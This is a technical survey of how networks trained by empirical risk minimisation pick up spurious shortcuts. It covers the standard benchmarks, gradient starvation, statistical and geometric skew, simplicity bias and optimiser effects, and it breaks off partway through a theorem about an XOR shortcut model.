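# Non-linear spurious correlations and low feature diversity in networks trained by empirical risk minimisation

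## Empirical risk minimisation, learned features and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. For example, ducks mostly appear on water in photographs, so a bird classifier may rely on the background and mislabel a duck standing on grass. Neural networks readily learn such shortcuts when their only training goal is a low average error, as is usual. In the simplest case, a shortcut is a single direction among the network's internal numbers, which an engineer could find with a linear test and then delete. But the network may hold the shortcut in a form that linear tests miss, and many of its internal numbers may carry the same information, which leaves little else to use once the shortcut fails.

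The usual training goal goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Suppose the training set holds n examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ, and let a loss function ℓ measure how wrong a prediction is. From a family of models F, ERM picks the one with the lowest average loss on those examples:

f̂ = argmin over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This average, the empirical risk, substitutes for the expected loss on new examples, which can't be computed because the data distribution is unknown. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a common choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), which falls towards zero as the margin, y·f(x), becomes large and positive. For a neural network, the search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

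The empirical risk formula does not distinguish good reasons for a low loss from bad ones. This does no harm as long as new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) consider cases where the distribution changes, and call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

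A deep classifier has two parts. All the layers but the last turn the input into a list of d numbers, Φ(x) = (Φ₁(x), …, Φ_d(x)). These layers are the featuriser, and each number is a feature. The last layer, the head, multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the products:

f(x) = w·Φ(x) = w₁Φ₁(x) + … + w_dΦ_d(x)

(The sum usually includes a constant term, and with more than two classes the head has one weight vector per class.) Because the head is linear, all the non-linear computation happens in the featuriser. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) describes the task of a deep classifier as building a final layer that a linear classifier can easily use.

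ERM trains the features and the head together, and the boundary between them is partly a matter of convention. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that applying any invertible transformation to the features and undoing it in the head leaves the predictor unchanged. A single coordinate therefore has no guaranteed meaning of its own, which matters when counting features or looking for "the" shortcut feature.

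### Birds, backgrounds, groups and environments

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset, in which a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds. They placed photographed birds on new backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The bird's appearance is a core feature because its relation to the label holds in every setting of interest. The background is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in training but may not do so elsewhere. The literature uses "feature" both for these properties of the image and for the network's features Φ(x), and a network has learned a property when Φ(x) encodes it.

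Label and background together divide the pictures into four groups. The shortcut gives the right label for waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, which are the majority groups, and the wrong label for the two minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Average accuracy barely registers the minority. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land, so a classifier that got all 56 wrong and everything else right would still score 98.8% on the training set. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy as well:

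worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of P(prediction is correct | example belongs to g)

For the classifier just described, this number is zero.

Groups presuppose that somebody has labelled the background of every picture. Often the only thing known is where a picture came from, and for that case the literature uses environments: sources of data, each with its own distribution over inputs and labels. Suppose that one nature reserve supplies pictures in which background and bird match 90% of the time, and another reserve supplies pictures in which they match 80% of the time. The look of the bird goes with the label equally well in both reserves, while the background does not, and that difference is a clue to which of the two is the shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues write the aim as a low value of

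R_OOD(f) = maximum over environments e in E_all of R_e(f),

where R_e(f) is the expected loss in environment e, and E_all includes environments that never appeared in training. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution.

Researchers cannot evaluate a maximum over all conceivable environments, so they hold out one or a few. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data from the training distribution, and OOD accuracy is accuracy on data from a different distribution. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) uses the terms in the same way.

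*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of distribution shift. In domain generalisation, the test environments are entirely new, such as a hospital that contributed no training data. In subpopulation shift, the training data include every kind of test example, but in different proportions. Worst-group accuracy suits subpopulation shift because a model that does well on every group does well on any mixture of them, but it does not guarantee good performance at a new hospital.

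### Two meanings of "non-linear spurious correlation"

In statistics, a correlation coefficient measures only linear association. Machine-learning authors use "correlation" more loosely, and Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, explicitly include non-linear relationships. The phrase "non-linear spurious correlation" can mean two different things, depending on what is non-linear.

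On one reading, the shortcut is a non-linear function of the input, which this report calls a non-linear shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in the synthetic data it uses to study simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the simplest predictive feature. One input takes the values −1, 0 and 1, with one class at 0 and the other at both ends. This input determines the label completely, but separating the classes takes two cut-offs. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) constructs non-linear shortcuts deliberately, for instance from the product of several inputs that are each +1 or −1. By contrast, whether a digit on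 a black background is red or green is a linear shortcut, because the sign of the total red brightness minus the total green brightness gives the colour.

On the other reading, the term refers to non-linear dependence between the learned features and a label, an attribute such as the background, or the environment. Researchers usually find out what information features contain by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a given property from the frozen features. Most probes are linear. The dependence is non-linear when a linear probe predicts the property no better than chance but a non-linear probe succeeds.

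An example with one learned feature z shows how this can happen. Suppose half the pictures have land backgrounds, all with z = 0, and the other half have water backgrounds, with z = −1 and z = +1 equally often. The average of z is then zero for both backgrounds. A probe of the form wz + b, fitted by least squares or logistic regression, does best with w = 0, so it gives the same output for every picture and is no more accurate than chance. A probe fitted to z² instead classifies every picture correctly. However, a cut-off set by hand at z = 0.5 would classify three quarters of the pictures correctly, so whether a linear probe detects the background depends on how one fits and scores the probe.

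Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, build this dependence into a definition. A property is linearly represented at a given layer of a given model, over a given distribution of inputs, if some linear map of that layer predicts it with an expected loss below a stated tolerance. Whether a property is linearly represented may therefore change with the layer, the inputs or the loss.

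If a non-linear probe can approximate any function, its success may come from its own power and not from the features, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns. Tools that erase a property using linear classifiers have the opposite limitation, and *Amnesic Probing* (2020) states explicitly that its procedure removes only information that is linearly present.

A non-linear shortcut and non-linear dependence can each occur without the other. In the earlier example, the input x is 0 for one class and −1 or 1 for the other. If two hidden units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), their sum is |x|, which is 0 for the first class and 1 for the second. A linear head with equal weights on the two units can therefore separate the classes with one cut-off, so the shortcut is non-linear in the input but linear in the features. A featuriser is meant to make such conversions, and it makes them for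 shortcuts as well as for core features. Accordingly, Qiu and colleagues test for their non-linear shortcuts by refitting a linear last layer.

Conversely, a linear shortcut such as colour can become non-linear in the learned features. Suppose an engineer shifts these features so that red and green digits have the same average in every coordinate. A linear probe fitted by least squares can then no longer predict colour, but a non-linear classifier still can if the features of red digits are more spread out than those of green digits.

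Confusion can also arise because the non-linear element may be the true rule rather than the shortcut. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), the label is the exclusive-or of two inputs, and there is also a simpler shortcut.

### Learned, used or duplicated

When a network fails on waterbirds in a forest, the explanation that it "learned the background instead of the bird" conflates three questions that need separate evidence.

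A probe can test whether the featuriser learned what the bird looks like, provided that it can't use the background to predict the label. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fit a new linear classifier to the features, using held-out data with groups of equal size so that background no longer predicts label. They use its worst-group accuracy to measure how well the core feature can be decoded. The same procedure with the background as the target measures how well the shortcut can be decoded. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the features may lack the property or encode it only non-linearly.

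The head may put almost no weight on a feature that the probe finds easily. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation (from the input to the features) from its use (from the features to the output), and they stress that probing alone cannot establish use. Establishing use requires an intervention. Shah and colleagues intervene on the input by replacing one part of each test example with the same part of another example drawn at random, which breaks that part's link to the label. The model depended entirely on that part if accuracy falls to chance, and did not use it if neither accuracy nor the output scores change.

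Feature diversity is the degree to which features carry different information. A network with a hundred exact copies of one background detector, each with a head weight of 0.01, produces the same output as a network with a single copy of weight 1, so the two networks always have the same accuracy. Measuring feature diversity therefore requires comparing the features with one another, using measures such as effective rank or the Vendi Score.

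The head can only use features that the featuriser supplies, but it may ignore some of them. For example, one coordinate may encode the bird accurately but have a weight near zero, while fifty others encode the background redundantly and have large weights. Replacing only the head could then fix the classifier, but it would not help if the featuriser had never learned to encode the bird.

### The datasets

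The same few datasets recur throughout this literature. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) reports that the best-performing methods differ between benchmarks. Some benchmarks contain a shortcut that their makers planted and whose strength they can adjust, while others record a change of place or time in which nobody has isolated the shortcut.

Arjovsky and colleagues made ColoredMNIST from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They label each digit by whether it is below 5 and flip the label at random in 25% of cases. They then colour the digit red or green so that colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% at test. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each environment to a pair (α, β). In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution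 Generalization* (2023), by Chen, Huang and colleagues, α is the chance that shape disagrees with the label and β the chance that colour does. Their ColoredMNIST-025 is the original task, with training pairs (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), so colour predicts the label better than shape. In their ColoredMNIST-01, the training pairs are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), so shape predicts the label better.

Shah and colleagues make MNIST-CIFAR images by stacking an MNIST digit and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always appears with a car, and a one with a truck. Either half is enough to predict the label, but the digit is much simpler. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) uses a ten-class version in which each digit is always paired with the same class of photograph in training, but with a random one at test.

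Waterbirds has 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images in addition to its 4,795 training images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). The proportions of the four groups differ between the training and test sets, so Izmailov and colleagues weight the test groups by their training shares when they report average accuracy.

**CelebA** contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, according to *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018). The task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, and gender is the shortcut, since 94% of the images of blond people show women. The smallest training group, blond men, has 1,387 images out of 162,770. Like Waterbirds, CelebA changes the balance of groups seen in training and has no unseen test environment.

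The other three come from WILDS, Koh and colleagues' suite of ten datasets with distribution shifts that arise in real applications. Lynch and colleagues object that WILDS contains no explicit spurious correlation between environment and label, so a model may fail there for reasons other than a shortcut.

In **Camelyon17**, the model predicts whether a small patch of a microscope slide of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The patches come from five hospitals, which differ in how they stain their slides, among other things. The test patches come from a hospital that is not in the training set. The score is average accuracy.

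**FMoW** (Functional Map of the World) is a dataset for classifying the use of a building or plot of land into one of 62 categories from a satellite image. Training images date from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later, and the score is accuracy in the worst of five world regions. The benchmark therefore combines a shift over time with a subpopulation shift across regions.

**iWildCam.** The model identifies which of 182 species appears in a photograph from a camera trap, a fixed camera triggered by heat or motion. Training and test photographs come from different cameras, so lighting, vegetation and the local mix of species all change. The metric is macro F1, which averages a score for each species that penalises both missed animals and false alarms, so rare species count as much as common ones.

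## How an easy shortcut slows the learning of other features

Once a model classifies a training example correctly and confidently, that example has almost no further effect on the weights. A shortcut that produces confident answers early in training therefore removes much of the signal the network could have used to learn the core feature.

This follows from the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), whose slope with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the sigmoid function. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes the head's weight on feature j by

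Δwⱼ = η · (1/n) Σᵢ σ(−mᵢ) · yᵢΦⱼ(xᵢ)

The product yᵢΦⱼ(xᵢ) is positive when feature j favours the correct label on example i, and σ(−mᵢ) scales that example's contribution to the gradient. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0025 at 6. It also scales the gradients that reach the featuriser, since they pass through the same output. If the background alone gives a picture a margin of 6, the picture's contribution to the gradient is about 200 times smaller than at the start for every weight, including those that could have come to encode the bird.

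Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for this effect in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They applied it to features that differ in frequency. A feature that occurs in every example of a class slows the learning of one that occurs in only some of them. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features that differ in strength. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap along the horizontal axis, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

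Their formal result concerns very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of their parameters (the neural tangent kernel regime). They split such a network's behaviour into orthogonal directions, each with a strength sⱼ and a response zⱼ, which measures how far the trained network relies on that direction. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the final response to feature 2:

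dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

Pezeshki and colleagues prove this inequality for two classes and two features, when feature 1 is stronger and the two features overlap slightly in the examples where they occur. If each feature had its own examples, neither would starve the other. Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that starvation is beneficial if the dominant feature still works at test time, because it keeps the network from overfitting to weaker features.

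### A linear example with two coordinates

Let each input be x = (b_c·y, b_s·a), where the label y and the background a are each +1 or −1. The first coordinate is the core feature, with size b_c = 1, and the second is the shortcut, with size b_s = 4. The model is linear, f(x) = w_c·x₁ + w_s·x₂, and both weights start at zero.

Suppose first that a = y in every training example. All examples then have the same margin, m = w_c + 4w_s, and with very small steps the weights grow at the rates

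dw_c/dt = σ(−m) and dw_s/dt = 4σ(−m),

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The weights therefore stay proportional to (1, 4). If they equal k·(1, 4), the core feature contributes k to the margin and the shortcut contributes 16k, so the core feature supplies 1/17 of the total. On a test example with a flipped shortcut the margin is k − 16k = −15k. The model gets every such example wrong, and longer training only makes it more confident.

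The ratio of 1 to 4 comes from the scale of the inputs and would be the same under any loss that depends only on the margin. Whitening, which rescales features to a common variance, targets this kind of imbalance. Starvation is a separate effect that determines how large k becomes. Solving the equations gives m + exp(m) = 17t + 1, so at t = 100 the core weight is 0.44, compared with 4.57 without the shortcut.

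Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, a remedy that replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This keeps margins moderate, so the gradient shrinks less. In their two-dimensional task, it restored the curved boundary. It could not help in the linear example, because all the training examples have the same margin and changing that margin keeps the weights in a 1 to 4 ratio.

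Now let 5% of the training examples have a = −y. The core feature still predicts every label, but the shortcut is wrong on this minority. At the start all examples count equally, so the first step moves the weights in the direction of the average of y·x, which is (1, 3.6). This changes the minority's margin in proportion to 1 − 4 × 3.6 = −13.4, so the model initially gets worse on the minority.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a general condition for this. If β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α is the share of majority examples, the shortcut dominates early training when

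β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Fazla and Hashemi prove, again for very wide networks, that under this condition every majority example has a positive expected margin and every minority example a negative one for an initial period of training. In the linear example, the strengths are the squared sizes, 16 and 1, and the condition holds when the majority exceeds 53.1%. A strong feature can therefore dominate early training even if its correlation with the label is weak. They also trained a standard image network on Waterbirds and recorded its outputs separately for the bird and the background of each picture. The outputs for the background settled much earlier. A bird cut out of its picture is unlike anything in the training set, so these outputs are only a rough guide to what the network had learned about birds.

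The shortcut's early lead is temporary. When a linear model can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually approaches the direction of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Here that requires w_c + 4w_s ≥ 1 for the majority and w_c − 4w_s ≥ 1 for the minority. The smallest solution is w_c = 1 and w_s = 0, so in the limit the model uses only the core feature.

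The shortcut's contribution becomes negligible relative to the core feature's only after extremely long training. The calculation is easier with the exponential loss, exp(−m), which behaves like the logistic loss once margins are large. The shortcut's contribution to the majority's margin, 4w_s, rises to ½·log(0.95/0.05) = 1.47 and stays there. The core feature's contribution keeps growing, but only logarithmically in t. The shortcut contributes 39% as much as the core feature at t = 100, 18% at t = 10,000 and 11% at t = 1,000,000. By t = 100 the model classifies the minority correctly, but it would misclassify a minority example whose background was 2.6 times as strong as those in training.

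### Statistical and geometric skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, attribute this slow convergence to what they call a statistical skew. They wanted to explain why models trained by ERM rely on shortcuts even when the shortcuts are unnecessary. Earlier explanations assumed either that the core feature was noisy, so that the shortcut added information, or that the shortcut was simpler than the core feature. The paper therefore studies tasks in which a linear function of the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the core feature has the same distribution in every environment. The shortcut in these tasks takes only two values and is independent of the core feature given the label.

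For such tasks, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's provably shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. The upper bound is proportional to log(p/(1 − p))/log t, where p is the share of examples on which the shortcut is right. This bound is zero at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The theorem assumes that the core feature has the same distribution in the majority and the minority, so the two groups differ only in size.

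Nagarajan and colleagues tested the effect in neural networks by changing only how often the shortcut agreed with the label. They made two copies of each image in a set, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that disagreed. In a second dataset, they duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the max-margin classifier is the same for both datasets. Networks trained on the second dataset still relied more on the shortcut, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs. This is good evidence that frequency alone matters in non-linear networks too, at least for shortcuts added deliberately.

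A geometric skew is a different problem because it affects the max-margin classifier itself, so unlimited training does not remove it. It appears in the linear example once the inputs contain details that a model can memorise. Suppose there are 100 training examples, 95 in the majority and 5 in the minority, and each has its own coordinate that equals 10 for that example and 0 for the others. These coordinates represent the incidental details of a picture, such as the exact arrangement of the leaves.

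Without the shortcut, the smallest weight vector that gives all 100 examples a margin of 1 has a squared length of 0.50, with the core feature and memorisation each supplying half of every margin. Fitting only the five minority examples takes a squared length of just 0.048, because memorising so few examples adds little length. When the shortcut is available, the smallest weight vector that fits all the examples therefore uses it for most of the majority's margin and memorises the minority. This solution has a squared length of 0.19, and the core feature contributes 0.19 to the margin while the shortcut contributes 0.68 on the majority. On a new minority example, a picture with a mismatched background, the private coordinates used for memorisation are all zero, so the margin is 0.19 − 0.68 = −0.49 and the model misclassifies the picture despite fitting every training example.

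Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let r be the length of the weight vector needed to fit the minority without the shortcut, divided by the length needed to fit the whole training set without it. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies approximately

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

(The full statement adds a correction, which is small if fitting the whole set without the shortcut requires large weights.) As r falls towards 0, the weight on the shortcut must rise towards 1, and flipping the shortcut then changes the margin from 1 to −1. As r approaches 1, the upper bound forces the weight down to 0.

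The argument depends on larger training sets needing larger weights. The researchers observed this growth for a linear classifier on 50,000 random features of MNIST digits, and for a similar classifier on CIFAR-10, but did not prove that it must occur. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain more rare, difficult examples. For neural networks, where the margin has no equally clear meaning, they measured how far the weights moved from their initial values. That distance grew with dataset size under a fixed learning rate but levelled off when the learning rate decayed, so the evidence for deep networks is weaker.

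In one of their experiments, they tinted most pictures of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, with no link between tint and species, and then tested a network only on green pictures. Its accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. They traced the fall to a spurious correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels, which nobody would notice by looking at the pictures.

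### When neither feature is perfect

Unlike in the cases so far, the core feature in ColoredMNIST does not predict every label. Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified version of that task, in which each input contains a core signal and a shortcut signal of equal size, and the rest is noise. As in ColoredMNIST, the core signal has an error rate of 25%, and the shortcut has error rates of 10% and 20% in the two training environments. They study a two-layer convolutional network, which has a linear activation function in the main theorem.

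With enough data and a suitable starting point, ERM provably learns both signals at the same time but gains more of the shortcut at every step. For the first steps, this follows from the update formula. A signal that is wrong a fraction q of the time has an average agreement with the label of 1 − 2q, which is 0.5 for the core signal and 0.7 for the shortcut. Since the signals have equal size, the shortcut initially grows 1.4 times as fast. The general condition for the shortcut to grow faster is that the core signal's error rate exceeds the shortcut's average error rate.

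This model would still rely on the shortcut even with unlimited data and training. The best linear predictor weights each signal by the log-odds that it is right, which gives log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for the core signal and log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for the shortcut, so its prediction follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues report an OOD accuracy of 17.1% for ERM on the original task, and 73.1% on the variant in which shape predicts the label better than colour.

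The theorem also explains how a network that has learned the core feature can still fail when the shortcut flips. The weights contain both signals, but the stronger one dominates the output. If training is short, however, the core signal may have barely begun to grow because it starts more slowly.

### The MNIST-CIFAR experiment

Shah and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration that a simple feature can completely displace a complex one. They trained four standard image classifiers (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) on 50,000 MNIST-CIFAR images, and all four reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the digits in the test images with random ones, the outputs no longer had any relation to the label. Replacing the photographs with random ones hardly changed the outputs, including the networks' confidence.

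A GoogLeNet trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so they were useful for predicting the label. A synthetic version had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each sufficient to predict the label. A network with 2,000 hidden units again relied only on the simple feature. Using larger models, averaging several networks or training on deliberately perturbed inputs did not change this.

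Gradient starvation explains part of this result. The digits soon give every training example a large margin, and there is no minority of examples in which digit and label disagree, so the gradient shrinks and nothing makes it grow again. Consistent with this, *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* reports no rise in OOD accuracy late in training on images of this kind. In the linear example, which has such a minority, OOD accuracy does eventually rise with longer training.

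The complexity of the other features also slows their learning. Shah and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer whose inputs include two perfect predictors. One is a linear input, which is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and the second is the three-valued input that needs two cut-offs. They prove that after a few steps of training, the weights on the linear input are larger than those on the second by a factor of about √d, up to logarithmic terms, where d is the number of inputs. In the second input, the values −1 and +1 cancel in the average of y·x, so the first steps do little to make the network use it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves a related result about learning order when the true rule is of the exclusive-or type.

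Networks can rely on a simple feature even when complex features predict better. In another synthetic dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features allowed 100%. Small networks trained on all the features relied only on the simple one and scored 94% to 95% on test data. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and other settings did not help, but the same networks reached 100% after the researchers removed the simple feature. With that feature present, training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9%, well above test accuracy, which suggests that the networks had memorised most of the examples the simple feature could not explain, as the max-margin classifier does in the example with private coordinates.

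These results all concern data built to contain features of very different complexity. Shah and colleagues conjecture that they extend to natural images, but in most natural datasets no shortcut predicts the label perfectly.

### How the amount of data changes the outcome

If a network relies on a shortcut and memorises the exceptions, more data should make that strategy harder. The example with private coordinates supports this. When the training set grows from 100 to 2,000 examples, with 5% still in the minority, the core feature contributes 0.79 of the max-margin classifier's margin and the shortcut contributes 0.18. A new minority example then has a margin of +0.61, so the classifier gets it right.

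Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this intuition into a quantitative prediction. They treat training as data compression. To transmit the labels of N examples to somebody who already has the inputs, one can send a model and then the corrections to its predictions. The best model p minimises

L(p) + N·D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label caused by its imperfect predictions. Suppose a model based on the shortcut costs 100 bits and wastes 0.3 bits per label, while a model based on the core feature costs 1,000 bits and wastes none. The shortcut is cheaper up to N = 900/0.3 = 3,000 examples, and the core feature is cheaper after that.

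The bits in a neural network's description are hard to count directly, so Marty and colleagues estimate them. They train networks on larger and larger samples and add up how much worse each intermediate network predicts the next labels than the final network does. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

Their theory also implies that more data can do harm. Some shortcuts are complex, such as subtle marks that reveal which hospital a scan came from. If using them improves predictions in training, that improvement will outweigh their added complexity once the dataset is large enough. As the dataset grows, the network would then rely first on a simple shortcut, then on the core feature, and finally on a complex shortcut.

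To test this, the researchers added a third cue to coloured digits, a small watermark drawn from a bank of random patterns. They trained networks on datasets of many sizes and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each cue. As the dataset grew, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape in one set of experiments, and from shape to the watermarks in another. The first switch happened at a smaller dataset size when colour was noisier, and the second at a larger size when the bank had more watermarks. The predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976.

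That is a strong result for a theory of this kind, but the setting suits the theory well. The candidate models each use a single cue, whereas trained networks shifted gradually and mixed cues near the switching points. Real images also contain many partly predictive features that nobody can separate so cleanly. The theory does agree with Shah and colleagues' results on MNIST-CIFAR, where the digit is easy to learn and predicts the label perfectly. D(p) is therefore zero, and no amount of additional data would make it worthwhile to learn the photographs.

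### Whether a different optimiser helps

Plain gradient descent moves fastest along the directions with the largest gradients. Muon, an optimiser recently adopted for training large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, removes most of this difference in speed. A layer's gradient is a matrix G that factors as USVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and the diagonal matrix S contains their strengths. Muon replaces G with an approximation of UVᵀ, so every direction in the gradient gets a step of about the same size.

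Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon in networks with two linear layers and a squared-error loss. Gradient descent learns the components of the task one after another, from strongest to weakest, while the simplified Muon learns them all at once and at the same speed. Earlier work had suggested that this would protect weak core features from strong shortcuts.

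Dragutinović and colleagues added one pixel to each MNIST digit, in a position that depended on the class, and tested the networks on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses random batches of examples, reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon. The digit was then the stronger feature, so SGD learned it first, while Muon learned the pixel alongside it. When the pixel was bright, it was the stronger feature and Muon did better. Learning features evenly therefore helps when the shortcut is the stronger feature but hurts when the core feature is. The comparison uses the best accuracy during training, which a developer could find only with test data that lack the shortcut, and they leave open what happens in large models.

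The shortcut dominates in MNIST-CIFAR, so Muon should have an advantage there. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) used Muon to train small fully connected networks on this dataset and tested them by swapping the classes of one half of the image. Even with Muon, the networks did not learn to use the photographs, but they did after repeated rounds of projected gradient descent, which blocks the main weight directions of earlier networks.

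The linear example suggests why both results can hold. When a = y in every training example, the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 4). As a matrix, it has one row and therefore one direction, so Muon can change the length of the step but not the 1-to-4 ratio. Muon can even out two features only where they appear as separate directions in a layer's gradient. This may be more likely for the bright pixel and the digit than for a digit and a photograph that always occur together in a two-class task, though neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

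## When the shortcut and the true rule differ in complexity

In the linear example, the core feature and the shortcut were equally simple and differed only in size. The true rule can also be a more complicated function of the input than the shortcut. In the smallest such case, the shortcut is a single input and the true rule is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two others, which no linear model can compute. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a two-layer network trained on such data can end up relying on the shortcut alone. The analysis follows both layers while the features form. Fazla and Hashemi's theorem, by contrast, applies to very wide networks, whose features barely change during training.

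Each input x has d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two coordinates differ and −1 when they match. The third coordinate, x₃, is the shortcut and equals the label with probability 1 − λ, so λ is the share of minority examples. The remaining d − 3 coordinates are random noise. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone predicts the label, since y·x₁ and y·x₂ both average zero. The average of y·x₃ is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 when λ = 0.1.

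The network has p neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/p) Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x)

A neuron is active on an input if wⱼ·x is positive and contributes nothing otherwise. This cut-off at zero, known as ReLU, is the network's only non-linearity. LaBonte and Muthukumar train all the weights by SGD on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch of examples at every step, so memorising the minority examples does not help.

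### The shortcut's head start

The analysis splits each neuron's weights into four parts. A neuron with a positive output weight v raises the output, so it should respond to inputs that begin (1, −1) or (−1, 1), which have the label +1. The component of its first two weights along (1, −1) is therefore the signal part, and the component along (1, 1) is the opposing part. For a neuron with a negative v, these two definitions are swapped. The weight on x₃ is the spurious part, and the weights on the noise inputs form the orthogonal part. For example, if v is positive and the weights begin (3, 1, 2), the signal part is (1, −1), the opposing part is (2, 2) and the spurious part is 2. Four neurons with only signal parts are enough to compute the rule.

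At the start of training the output is close to zero, so every example counts equally in the gradient. The spurious weight w₃ changes at a rate of about v(½ − λ). When a neuron would be active whatever the values of the signal inputs x₁ and x₂, the contributions to their weights cancel on average, because neither input alone is related to the label. The only net contribution to these weights comes from examples in which x₁ and x₂ determine whether the neuron is active.

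Such examples are rare at first. If the weight vector has length θ and points in a random direction, w₁ and w₂ are each about θ/√d, while the other inputs together contribute about θ to w·x. The first two inputs therefore tip the balance in only about one example in √d. With constants and powers of log d left out, the growth per step is

|w₃| grows by about η(|w₃| + θ)

‖w_sig‖ grows by at most about η(‖w_sig‖ + θ/√d)

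where η is the learning rate and ‖w_sig‖ is the length of the signal part. Both quantities grow in proportion to their own size, at rates of the same order, so nothing suppresses the signal yet. But the additive term, which gets the growth going, is smaller for the signal by a factor of about √d, or 100 when there are 10,000 inputs.

### Three phases and a theorem

Training begins with a very short phase, about √(log d / d)/η steps long, in which w₃ takes the same sign as v in every neuron. Neurons where both are positive are active mostly when x₃ = +1 and raise the output, while neurons where both are negative are active mostly when x₃ = −1 and lower it, so all the neurons push the prediction towards x₃. In the next phase, which lasts about (log log d)/η steps, w₃ grows exponentially until it dominates the other parts. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction equals x₃ on almost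 every input.

The third phase takes up most of the training. Majority examples now have a margin of about +m and minority examples a margin of about −m, and m keeps rising. The shortcut grows more slowly, with each step changing w₃ by about

η · w₃ · (1 − λ − σ(m))

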